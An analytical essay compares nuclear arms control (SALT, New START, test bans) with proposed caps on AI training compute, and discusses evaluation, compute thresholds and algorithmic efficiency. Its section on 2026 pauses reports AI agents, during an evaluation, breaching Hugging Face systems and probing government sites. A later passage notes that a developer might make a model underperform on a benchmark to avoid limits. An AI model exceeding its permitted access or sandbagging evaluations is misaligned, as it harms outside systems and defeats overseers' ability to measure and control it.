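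The timing suggests that the SALT I launcher freeze had only a small effect on the Soviet decision to acquire MIRVs. The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 two to three years after the freeze. A new missile takes longer than that to develop, so Soviet designers must have started before they knew the terms. The United States was also already deploying MIRVs, which gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to do the same whatever the launcher limit was. SALT I probably had more effect on how many warheads the Soviet Union put on each missile and how many silos it converted than on whether it acquired MIRVs.

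The change from counting only launchers to counting warheads as well gives some further evidence that ceilings redirect competition. The Minuteman III carried three warheads when treaties counted launchers. Under New START, which also limited warheads, the United States reduced each of its 400 deployed land-based missiles to a single warhead. It had other reasons to do so, including that a missile with one warhead is a less tempting target. Russia kept MIRVs under the same treaty because it had fewer launchers and needed several warheads on many of them to approach the warhead ceiling.

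Competition can also move to weapons that a treaty leaves out. DiNanno, the under secretary of state, complained that New START did not cover Russia's larger stock of tactical nuclear weapons, shorter-range weapons meant for regional war. However, SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) notes that the large increase in these weapons that the United States predicted in 2020 has still not happened.

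The record therefore supports a limited version of the redirection argument. The cruiser competition is the clearest case, because the treaty's limits show up in the ships' designs. The technology for putting multiple warheads on a missile came before the launcher ceiling, which mainly failed to stop it. That failure was still serious, because a missile could carry ten warheads and still count as one under the treaty. A ceiling on chips would be similarly vulnerable to anything that lets a developer get much more out of each chip.

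### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, President Putin had offered to keep to its central limits for another year, but without verification. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the United States never formally replied and that President Trump instead called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". On 11 February, Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Six days later, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, Assistant Secretary of State Yeaw denied that the two countries had informally agreed to do so.

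Russia's conditional promise has a precedent in SALT II, which the United States never ratified but agreed to follow as long as the Soviet Union did. The United States kept to the treaty's main limits until 1986. Informal restraint can therefore last for years, although in that case both governments had publicly accepted it.

The United States and Russia could both expand their deployed arsenals quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could add up to 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and, realistically, 400 to 500 to its submarines. Russia could add about 400 on land and 200 to 300 at sea. Bombers are the fastest option, since crews could load weapons stored at American bomber bases within days or weeks. If both countries loaded as many warheads as possible, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, but the organization considers that highly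 unlikely. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiations for New START, warned senators that Russia could pull ahead if both countries expanded.

In June SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, expected Russian and US deployments to rise in the coming years, with Russia mainly putting more warheads on each missile. It thought the United States might do the same and reactivate empty launchers. Russia also plans to field its new heavy missile, the Sarmat, by the end of 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Country Resources*.

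The United States wants the next agreement to include China, which makes it harder to choose a ceiling. SIPRI puts China's arsenal at about 620 warheads and says it is growing faster than any other country's. An equal ceiling at New START's level of 1,550 would let China more than double its force, while a lower one would require deep American and Russian cuts. China has refused to join disarmament negotiations at this stage and says the two larger powers must cut first.

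US–Russian nuclear talks were still at an impasse in August, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. But The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

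## Which stage of AI development corresponds to a nuclear test

A training cap resembles a test ban only if a large training run does for AI what an explosive test does for warheads. The MIRI draft relies on this resemblance when it cites the 150-kiloton limit as a precedent. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, also concentrates on training runs that use very large numbers of specialized chips, because verifying them looks relatively tractable. That is a sensible reason to start with large runs, but it doesn't show that they correspond to nuclear tests. Some other activity, such as evaluating a finished model, may correspond more closely.

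Four features make a nuclear test a useful thing to restrict:

1. *It is necessary for improvement.* A state needs it for most new designs.
2. *It yields information that nothing else yields.* Calculations and smaller experiments cannot replace it.
3. *It is a discrete event.* It has a place, a date and a physical boundary, since a chain reaction either sustains itself or does not.
4. *It is separate from making the weapon.* A state can close its test site and keep its warhead factory open.

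Six AI activities compare with a nuclear test as follows:

| Activity | Necessary for improvement | Unique information | Discrete event | Separate from making the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test | for new designs | yes | yes | yes |
| Small-scale experiments | yes | partly | no | yes |
| Large pre-training run | usually | partly | yes | no |
| Reinforcement learning | yes, at present | partly | partly | no |
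| Capability evaluation | partly | yes | partly | yes |
| Internal deployment | partly | partly | no | partly |
| Public release | no | partly | yes | yes |

*The scores are judgements, and the reasons for them follow.*

### Small-scale experiments

Before a developer commits months of computing to a large run, its researchers train many smaller models to find out which methods and data work. They also use existing models to generate training data, and they train models that the company never releases. This work takes most of the money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that the final runs behind its released models took less than a tenth of it. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on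 the Hong Kong stock exchange, and they show a similar pattern:

| Company | Period | R&D computing | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

*The last column multiplies the two before it.*

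These figures are rough. OpenAI's total comes from investor documents that included projections for the last quarter of the year. For the final runs, Epoch AI had to estimate what each released model cost, and it estimated that the largest of them, GPT-4.5, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. MiniMax's higher share falls to about 12 percent without Hailuo, its family of video models.

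The figures are also in dollars, while a training cap limits FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers stop to look for errors, so a dollar spent on experiments buys less computation than a dollar spent on a final run. If it bought half as much, final runs would still account for only about 18 percent of OpenAI's FLOP in 2024. The split may have changed since then, because OpenAI now buys much more computing. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, compared with about $7 billion for all its computing in 2024.

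Researchers therefore need small experiments, and these are separate from making the product because researchers run them to learn something, not to obtain the small model. But the experiments are a poor point of control because they are so numerous and have no natural minimum size. At $2 per H100-hour and 20 percent utilization, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $2.8 million. The $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on everything except final runs would have paid for about 1,600 runs of that size, each just within the MIRI draft's top threshold.

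The nearest equivalents to small AI experiments in warhead development are computer calculations and subcritical experiments, both of which the 1996 test ban permits. In both fields, a method that works on a small scale may fail on a large one. Denain and Wu give this as a reason to expect that companies at the frontier need to experiment more than companies that follow them.

### Pre-training and reinforcement learning

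A large pre-training run is the easiest AI activity to recognize as an event. It occupies tens of thousands of chips for months, and the developer decides beforehand to carry it out. But it is not discrete in the same sense as an explosion. A nuclear test sends out waves and particles that an international network of about 300 stations can detect from other countries. A training run gives off no comparable signal, so Baker suggests using mechanisms built into the chips, and inspections to confirm that nobody has removed or altered them. This is more like how inspectors account for nuclear material in civilian power programmes than how they monitor a test ban.

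Computation also has no equivalent of the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so they set their thresholds low. Negotiators of a training cap have to choose a cutoff on a continuous range, whereas a test ban can prohibit every nuclear explosion and still leave a clear category of permitted experiments.

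It is now less certain that developers need ever larger pre-training runs. OpenAI used to increase training computation about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation of GPT, but Epoch AI considers GPT-5 an exception because it used less than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was still more capable on most tasks. OpenAI achieved this by putting more work into post-training, though it still needed a large pre-trained model to start from.

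Much of that later work is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, usually many times. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Today's reasoning models and agents depend on this stage, so it meets the necessity criterion at least as well as pre-training does. It also yields some information, because the scores show how well the model is doing on its training tasks.

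Estimates of how much computation this stage takes are poor. In estimating OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI assumed that training the o-series, the company's first reasoning models, took somewhere between 1 and 30 percent as much computation as training the models they were built on. Scher and colleagues put R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at about 4×10^24 FLOP, against 3×10^24 for V3, the model it was made from. The difference is a quarter of R1's total, but both numbers are rounded, so the true share could be well below that or somewhat above it. Both estimates describe models that are now more than a year and a half old, and developers have expanded reinforcement learning since.

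This uncertainty matters for a treaty because a rule that counted only pre-training would miss a growing part of development. Counting FLOP across both stages is better but still favours reinforcement learning. Chips in this stage spend most of their time producing the attempts, which is inference, and Denain and Wu assume considerably lower utilization than in pre-training. The same chips running for the same number of days would therefore use less of the FLOP allowance. Inspectors would also find reinforcement learning harder to identify, because monitoring under the MIRI draft begins by working out whether chips are training new models or running existing ones, and a reinforcement learning run does both.

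### Evaluation, internal use and release

In a capability evaluation, the developer or an outside body gives a model a set of tasks and records how well it does, without changing its parameters. Of the six activities, this one provides information most like that from a nuclear test, as OpenAI's experience with its Astra model shows.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, the highest in its safety framework. At that level a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company gathered the further evidence it needed. Astra scored 100 percent on an existing benchmark but might have seen some of the material in training,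 so OpenAI built a new benchmark from 20 more recent flaws. Experts then tested the model against a hardened browser and operating system. On 1 September the company concluded that Astra met the threshold, which means that training had produced these abilities before anyone knew how far they went.

Evaluation is less clearly necessary for improvement. A developer that measured nothing would have trouble choosing between two versions of a model, but reinforcement learning would still work because it has its own scoring built in. Evaluation also isn't always a distinct event. Anyone who uses a model for real work learns something about its abilities, and a result can change when the tester supplies better tools or lets the model work for longer.

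Internal deployment means that a developer's own staff use a model inside the company, often before the public can. It has no counterpart in nuclear testing, since warheads do not help anyone design warheads. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes its most capable systems as driving research progress inside frontier companies, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports a more limited role. Between January and August, OpenAI's researchers gave agents longer and more complex tasks, mainly writing code and carrying out experiments, but rarely used them for high-level planning. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful attempts. Internal use therefore speeds up improvement but is not yet indispensable to it. It is also continuous, so a treaty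 would have no single act to prohibit, and it is only partly separate from production, because the model's work goes into its successor.

Public release does little directly to advance frontier capability, because it doesn't change what the model can do. It helps indirectly, since customers find uses and faults that the company's testers missed, and their payments help fund the next model. In arms control terms, release is more like handing weapons to troops or selling them abroad than testing them. A company can release a model gradually, as OpenAI planned to do by giving Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers first. Publishing a model's parameters makes its release irreversible. In its documentation for gpt-oss, a pair of models with published parameters, OpenAI noted that it would be unable to revoke access once they were out.

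### Test and production in one

A nuclear test destroys the device but gives the state measurements, better computer programs and the confidence to certify a design. The state must still manufacture every warhead it wants to field. A training run also tests the developer's methods, but it produces the first unit as well, because the resulting parameters are the finished product, or will be after some post-training. The developer can then produce more units by copying the parameters at almost no cost.

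This makes cheating more valuable under a training cap than under a test ban. A secret nuclear test gives a state information that it still has to turn into weapons, while a secret training run produces the forbidden model itself. A party with 10,000 H100s could pass the MIRI draft's top threshold in about six days, even at 16-bit precision and only 20 percent utilization. Test ban monitors succeed if they identify an explosion after it happens, but inspectors under a training cap have to detect the run before it ends or prevent anyone from assembling the chips in secret.

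Even prompt detection may not keep a developer from getting a useful model, because developers save copies of the parameters at intervals during training in case the hardware fails. If inspectors stop a run when it is four-fifths complete, the developer may already have a working model only somewhat weaker than the one it wanted, whereas half a nuclear explosion has no comparable value as a weapon.

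Because training both tests and produces a model, a training cap prevents a developer from making the larger model at all, whereas a test ban still lets a state build an untested design. In this respect the cap works more like a ban on building a new type of weapon. Warships are a closer precedent than warheads, because the first ship of a class served as the trial of its design and then joined the fleet. The Washington treaty's limit of 35,000 tons per battleship applied to each ship, just as a training cap applies to each model. Unlike a copy of a trained model, however, a second ship had to be built from scratch and counted against the navy's total tonnage.

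A treaty could try to recover the missing distinction by letting developers carry out a large run under supervision, evaluate the model and then delete it. The process would then destroy what it tested, as a nuclear test does. But the developer would still know which methods had worked. Denain and Wu point out that when most spending goes on exploration, a competitor that learns what works could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. The same reasoning applies to a developer that has deleted its own model. On OpenAI's 2024 figures, final runs cost about a tenth of the whole programme, so rebuilding the model would cost much less than developing it from scratch. Supervised runs would therefore shorten breakout time, much as a stock of proven warhead designs does.

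A ban on evaluation would restrain very little, even though evaluation seems to be the true counterpart of a nuclear test in this respect, since it yields knowledge and makes nothing. An untested warhead is a doubtful weapon because its owner has no harmless way to find out whether it works, whereas the owner of an unevaluated model can try it on ordinary tasks, where failure does little harm and trying again is easy. Under a ban, the model would still exist, but its dangers would be unmeasured and its users would discover them one by one.

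A ban on evaluating models could still delay some military uses where failures have serious consequences. An army might refuse to let an unevaluated model control weapons, just as it might refuse an untested warhead. But the ban would be very difficult to enforce, because evaluating a model and using it both consist of giving it tasks and looking at the output. Inspectors could not tell the two apart by observing the chips.

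### The stages that OpenAI paused in 2026

OpenAI interrupted its own work several times in 2026, and the interruptions show which stages a leading developer considered risky. In July, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity evaluation compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A cap on training computation would not have applied to the evaluation, because evaluations do not change a model's parameters.

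OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it announced on 18 August. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. In the meantime, it continued smaller training runs and evaluations, partly to test the new safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some of its training.

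The August measures handled the stages roughly as a test ban would. OpenAI treated one large reinforcement learning run as an event it could postpone, and used evaluations to help decide when the run could go ahead. It did not need to stop small experiments altogether, but it kept holding some back after the large run restarted.

After another incident in September, this time during a training run, OpenAI paused a much wider range of work. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) quotes the company as pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on those models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Los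 Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again.

OpenAI's monitoring rules changed in the same direction. Before the summer, they focused on internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had considered the riskiest activities. By August, they covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. For Astra, they covered every use with tools. Once a model could do serious damage by acting on a network, it mattered less whether the company was training, evaluating or deploying it.

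These events are better evidence about where accidents happen than about where improvement happens. OpenAI wanted to contain its models, and it resumed training after strengthening the barriers around them. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a fairly close parallel, since it reduced the harm from fallout without stopping weapon development. Stronger isolation for AI training and evaluation would similarly protect outsiders but do about as little to slow capability gains.

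### Which stage to restrict for which purpose

For an agreement to restrain frontier capability, the large training run is the best available counterpart of a nuclear test, if the rule covers both pre-training and reinforcement learning. A model's parameters change during these stages, which are much easier to observe than the experiments that precede them. Restricting those experiments would cover more of the work through which developers learn to build models, just as a ban on warhead calculations would cover more of the physics work behind a weapon. But inspectors would have to examine an enormous number of small jobs, or negotiators would have to restrict the research itself, as the MIRI draft does.

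If an agreement aims to find out how dangerous models are, evaluation is the right stage to regulate, and the agreement should require it. Baker gives an example of a rule that combines training and evaluation. Training of a large model would stop if its offensive cyber capabilities reached a certain level on an objective benchmark. The developer would evaluate saved copies of the model during training, so the limit would depend on what the model could do, as Scher and colleagues would prefer.

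Such a rule has two weaknesses that a computation cap avoids. First, the benchmark can show that a model has crossed the line only after the model exists, so the party that trained it has to be trusted or compelled to give it up. Second, a party that wants to continue training has a reason to make its model perform badly on the benchmark, for example by withholding tools it would have in real use. Astra's first perfect score raised the opposite problem, since a model that has seen the answers can look more capable than it is. An agreement would need outside testers with full access to the model, who would learn a good deal about its developer's methods.

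Rules on internal deployment can also prevent accidents like OpenAI's and slow the use of AI to build its successors. Slowing that use will become more important if agents come to need less human help. Rules on public release mainly affect who can use a capability that already exists. They matter most when a developer intends to publish a model's parameters, because no later agreement could recall the copies.

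## What a training cap does to frontier capability

A cap on large training runs can hold back frontier capability only as far as capability depends on training computation. So far, capability has depended heavily on it. But developers also get more capability from the same amount of computation every year, and a cap measured in FLOP does not prevent that.

### Why larger training runs produce better models

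A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. The loss falls in a regular way as developers add parameters and training data. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper, starts from a *scaling law*, an equation for this pattern that splits the loss into three parts. The first comes from having too few parameters, the second comes from having too little data, and the third would remain even with unlimited amounts of both, because text is never fully predictable. Adding parameters or data takes more computation, so a developer with more computation available can reduce the loss further.

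A treaty is concerned with what models can do, which loss measures only indirectly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. They then related a model's place on the scale to its training computation:

capability = k × ln(C) + b

Here C is the FLOP used in training, k is how much capability rises with extra computation, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. Because of the logarithm, every tenfold increase in C adds the same amount of capability, 0.39 units with their central estimate of 0.168 for k. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models' scores have risen by about 0.55 units a year.

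The main argument for a training cap is that models trained with less computation are less capable. A developer that uses a hundredth of the computation, with the same methods and data, gets a model 0.77 units weaker. That is about 17 months of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

### What a cap leaves free

The weakness is that b rises over time. Researchers usually express this as effective compute:

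E = C × A(t)

A(t) is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If A(t) is 6, a training run of 10^24 FLOP produces a model that would have taken 6×10^24 FLOP with the methods of the reference date. Capability depends on this effective compute, E, which is A(t) multiplied by the physical compute, C, but a cap limits only C. Similarly, the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests restricted yield but left engineers free to improve guidance.

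The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because A also includes gains from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that data may account for most of the improvement, as developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often machine-written text.

Ho and colleagues estimate that capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year with C held constant, compared with 0.55 when C grows too. Freezing training computation at its present level would therefore slow the frontier by a little under half, as long as A kept rising at the same rate. The other 0.25 units correspond to computation growing about 4.5-fold a year. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports similar growth, about fourfold a year, so the split is at least plausible.

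A cap far below the current frontier limits capability more, at least for a while. Suppose the best existing model took 10^26 FLOP to train. Under the MIRI draft, new models may use only 10^24 FLOP, so efficiency has to rise a hundredfold before a new model can match the old one. How long that takes depends on how fast A grows, which researchers have measured in several ways with very different results.

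### How fast efficiency rises

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that better methods alone halve the compute needed to reach a given loss every 8.4 months (95 percent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 3× a year. The data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training. The method also assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any one time, which is clearly false. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower.

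Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about 6× a year. To separate the effect of methods from the effect of computation, they estimate k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each with four models of different sizes built with the same recipe. The families imply rates of 5×, 4× and 20×, and the full range runs from 1× to 50×. The central estimate therefore depends on 12 models from one company, and it assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large runs.

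MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the computation needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. For each of a series of scores on a benchmark index, the analysis identifies the models that reached that score with less computation than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. The median rate across the scores is 16× a year, and a weighted average is nearly 60×.

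The individual rates run from 2× to about 30,000×, which casts doubt on the method. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, both known for using computation inefficiently, had inflated the result. The critic withdrew that objection because leaving both out lowered the average to 44× but did not change the median. Other objections still hold, such as that developers may have tuned later models to do well on benchmarks. The author expected a rate of 20× for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×.

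| Source | Approach | Gain per year | Uncertainty | Time for a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | scaling law fitted to older models | 3× | 1.8× to 6.3× | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | capability scale | 6× | 1× to 50× | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI | personal judgement, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× | 2 years |
| MIRI | cheapest model at each score | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× | 1.1 to 1.7 years |

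*The last column follows from the central estimates. The uncertainty in the first row converts the interval for the doubling time into yearly rates.*

Lower estimates have some independent support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a guess of about 4× a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a figure of about 3× from a study of open-model prices. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-3 with OpenAI's much newer gpt-oss-20b suggests 2× to 5× a year. The two models took the same training computation, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on a broad multiple-choice exam.

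Algorithmic efficiency (A) appears to grow severalfold a year, and the evidence doesn't support a much more precise estimate. At that rate, the MIRI cap would keep new models below the existing frontier for one to four years, if nothing else slowed the growth of A.

### Whether efficiency gains need large runs

Those times assume that A keeps growing when C stops. It may not, because some methods help only in large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing modern improvements from a small language model one at a time. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten, whereas the standard estimate for 2012 to 2023 is a factor of 22,000.

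They found much of the missing gain by comparing designs at different scales. The *Transformer*, the network design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less computation than its predecessor to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. From the trend among notable models, they took about 10^22 FLOP as the scale of a training run in 2023. Extrapolating to that scale, they could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from the move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data, two changes that matter more as runs grow. For runs held at 10^16 FLOP, they estimated a gain of only about 20-fold over ten years, or 35 percent a year.

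If this pattern also holds for large models, part of the apparent growth in A is growth in C, and a cap restrains capability more than the formula implies. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computation "may substantially slow" algorithmic progress.

The figures for 2023 call for caution because they extrapolate across four orders of magnitude from the largest experiments, which used about 10^18 FLOP. They also describe runs of about 10^22 FLOP, only about a hundredth of the MIRI cap, so developers under the cap would keep every gain that appears at that scale and lose only those that need more than 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI adds that capabilities recently rose for a year without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

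A cap could also slow the discovery of new methods, since researchers need computation for their experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computation needed to develop 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed under either a cap equal to the computation used to train GPT-2 (2019) or a limit of eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no computation. These caps apply to a research team's total use, so a cap on each individual run would restrict experiments even less.

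The study leaves out failed experiments, most later work to confirm that a method holds up at scale, and whatever companies have kept secret. The computation used to develop new methods has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, the median innovation among those that need significant computation would take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might then slow research noticeably.

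The two studies are compatible, as the Transformer shows. It took little compute to invent, but its advantage grew with scale. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the original paper used 4×10^19 FLOP on eight chips, 1/250 of the amount at which the MIRI draft starts to require approval. Under a cap, researchers could probably keep inventing methods, but they would find it harder to tell which ones work in large runs, and they could not use those that help only above the cap. A party that later broke the agreement might benefit from several such methods at once.

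### Distillation and the ranking of models by FLOP

Training computation is an imperfect guide to a model's capability. GPT-5 was probably trained with less computation than GPT-4.5, but Ho and colleagues give it a higher capability score, 2.65 at its high reasoning setting against 2.09 for GPT-4.5. By their formula, OpenAI would have needed about 28 times GPT-4.5's training computation to reach GPT-5's score with GPT-4.5's methods. Part of the difference comes from letting GPT-5 work longer on each question, which uses more computation at inference rather than in training. Companies also need different amounts of training computation to reach similar performance at about the same time. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, with roughly a fifth of the training computation.

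The ranking is least reliable after *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of Google's language model BERT with 3 percent of the training computation, not counting the computation used to train BERT itself.

Distillation can bring a small model close to its teacher, but it doesn't take a developer beyond the best teacher available. Under the MIRI draft, people could still run existing models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and use them as teachers. New models could therefore approach today's frontier quickly and then progress more slowly, because no stronger teacher would exist. This is one reason the catch-up rates in the MIRI analysis are higher than estimates of progress at the frontier, and why they are a better guide to the first years of such a cap than to later ones.

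A treaty could count the computation a teacher model uses to generate training data toward the student model's cap. The EU's AI Act recommends including the computation used to generate synthetic data in a model's total. The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that optimizes a model's parameters, which seems to exclude that computation. The draft could still restrict distillation in runs above 10^22 FLOP by leaving distillation off the list of approved techniques.

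### Criticism and defence of FLOP thresholds

Critics of compute thresholds argue that cases like these make FLOP a poor measure of danger. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, warned in 2024 that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that record amounts of computation are still sufficient for frontier capability but less necessary than before, so even the strictest controls would not stop progress. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international body to control advanced AI, accepted the same limitation. It would cap computation to enforce a moratorium, but only while computation remained a strong proxy for capability.

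An article in War on the Rocks distinguishes rising efficiency from cheating. Inspectors may miss a hidden cluster or undercount a run spread across several firms. Rising efficiency, however, lets a permitted run produce more capability, so a cap can fail even if every party obeys it and inspectors count every operation correctly.

Heim and Koessler defend thresholds mainly on practical grounds. A developer can estimate the computation before a run starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without learning how the model works. Developers who use less computation to avoid the threshold usually get a weaker model. Effective compute would track risk better, but it is much harder to measure because inspectors would have to agree on a value of A for each developer, and researchers cannot say whether A grows by a few percent a year or fiftyfold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against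 Legal Loopholes* (2025) also stresses that thresholds can identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, though imperfectly.

This defence supports a filter better than a ban. Heim and Koessler want a threshold to trigger notification, evaluation and further scrutiny, as the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act largely does. They argue that computation alone should not determine which safety measures a developer must finally adopt. Catching a harmless model leads only to some extra testing under a filter, but under a ban it means nobody gets the model. Missing a dangerous model is also worse under a ban, which may have no later check to find it.

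Scher and colleagues settled for a cap on training FLOP because nobody can predict a model's capabilities before training, and they set the cap low to compensate. A low cap rules out many useful models but leaves a margin for error. That margin shrinks as A grows, so a fixed cap becomes less cautious over time.

### Restricting research as well

The MIRI draft tries to slow the growth of A directly by banning some research into AI methods. Scher and colleagues give three reasons:

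- *Steady progress.* Even at 3× a year, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models, and it would no longer be enough to monitor data centres.
- *Sudden jumps.* One invention can bring years of progress with little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' progress at 3× a year.
- *Other approaches.* A successful alternative to deep learning might need far less computation from the start.

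The ban would cover work that makes general AI more capable, but not narrow applications. To enforce it, governments would interview researchers, gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the code for runs above 10^22 FLOP, because a new method would be evidence of banned research. The drafters believe this is feasible partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

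Restricting research goes further than nuclear test bans, which leave warhead calculations legal. The drafters call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that few governments try to monitor or shape algorithmic research, partly because they worry about harming innovation and doubt they can oversee it.

Verification is the more serious problem. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett points out that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that states may not let inspectors into classified programmes. Even a state with no secret programme would have trouble proving that it had none. Chip monitoring would not help much, since half of the 36 innovations in the earlier study needed no more than eight H100s, and the draft allows clusters of up to 16 without supervision. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, rules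 for human researchers will matter much less.

The scope of the ban is also hard to define. If much of the growth in A comes from data, the ban has to cover selecting and producing training data. Companies do similar work for the narrow applications the draft is meant to protect, so inspectors would often have to judge what the data are for.

Even so, a cap that is meant to last probably needs some restriction. Barnett expects governments to need it to restrain progress for more than a few months, and considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Even an imperfect restriction would be useful, because efficiency gains compound. If it slowed the growth of A from 6× to 2× a year, a hundredfold gain would take 6.6 years instead of 2.6.

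### The models that already exist

A cap leaves in place the best model that exists when it takes effect. The MIRI draft lets people keep running existing models, and Barnett justifies this by saying that none of them is yet catastrophically dangerous. Governments would also find it hard to withdraw them. Developers have published the parameters of many, and even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, so nobody could prove that every copy had been deleted.

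If a developer had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or largely automate AI research, a training cap would come too late to contain it. Governments would also have to control inference, on far smaller clusters than those that train frontier models.

Developers could also improve existing models through post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning training was worth about a tenfold increase in pre-training computation. On Ho and colleagues' scale, this is 0.39 units, or about eight months of frontier progress, and it would add to the capability of the best model available.

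The draft's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training is meant to prevent large improvements of this kind. It is strictest for the largest models. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much computation as pre-training. The limit is 0.1 percent of pre-training computation for a model that took 10^26 FLOP to pre-train, and about 3 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which took 3×10^24. But post-training is also becoming more efficient, and developers have published too little about how much computation they use for it for anyone to estimate the rate reliably. Small changes to old models could therefore advance the frontier again before any new model under the cap catches up with them.

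## Training thresholds that stay fixed, rise or fall

Better methods let developers get more capability out of each FLOP, so a treaty that caps training runs has to specify whether the cap stays fixed, falls as methods improve, or rises. This choice soon matters more than the starting figure. If two caps start at 10^24 FLOP, and one doubles each year while the other falls to a third of its previous level each year, the first permits nearly 8,000 times as much effective compute as the second after five years.

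### Three schedules from the same start

The comparison rests on four assumptions:

- *Starting point.* The cap is 10^24 FLOP in year zero, and developers always train right up to it.
- *Efficiency.* Algorithmic efficiency rises 3× a year for runs of every size, which is near the low end of the estimates.
- *No cap.* Without an agreement, the largest training run would grow 5× a year from 10^26 FLOP.
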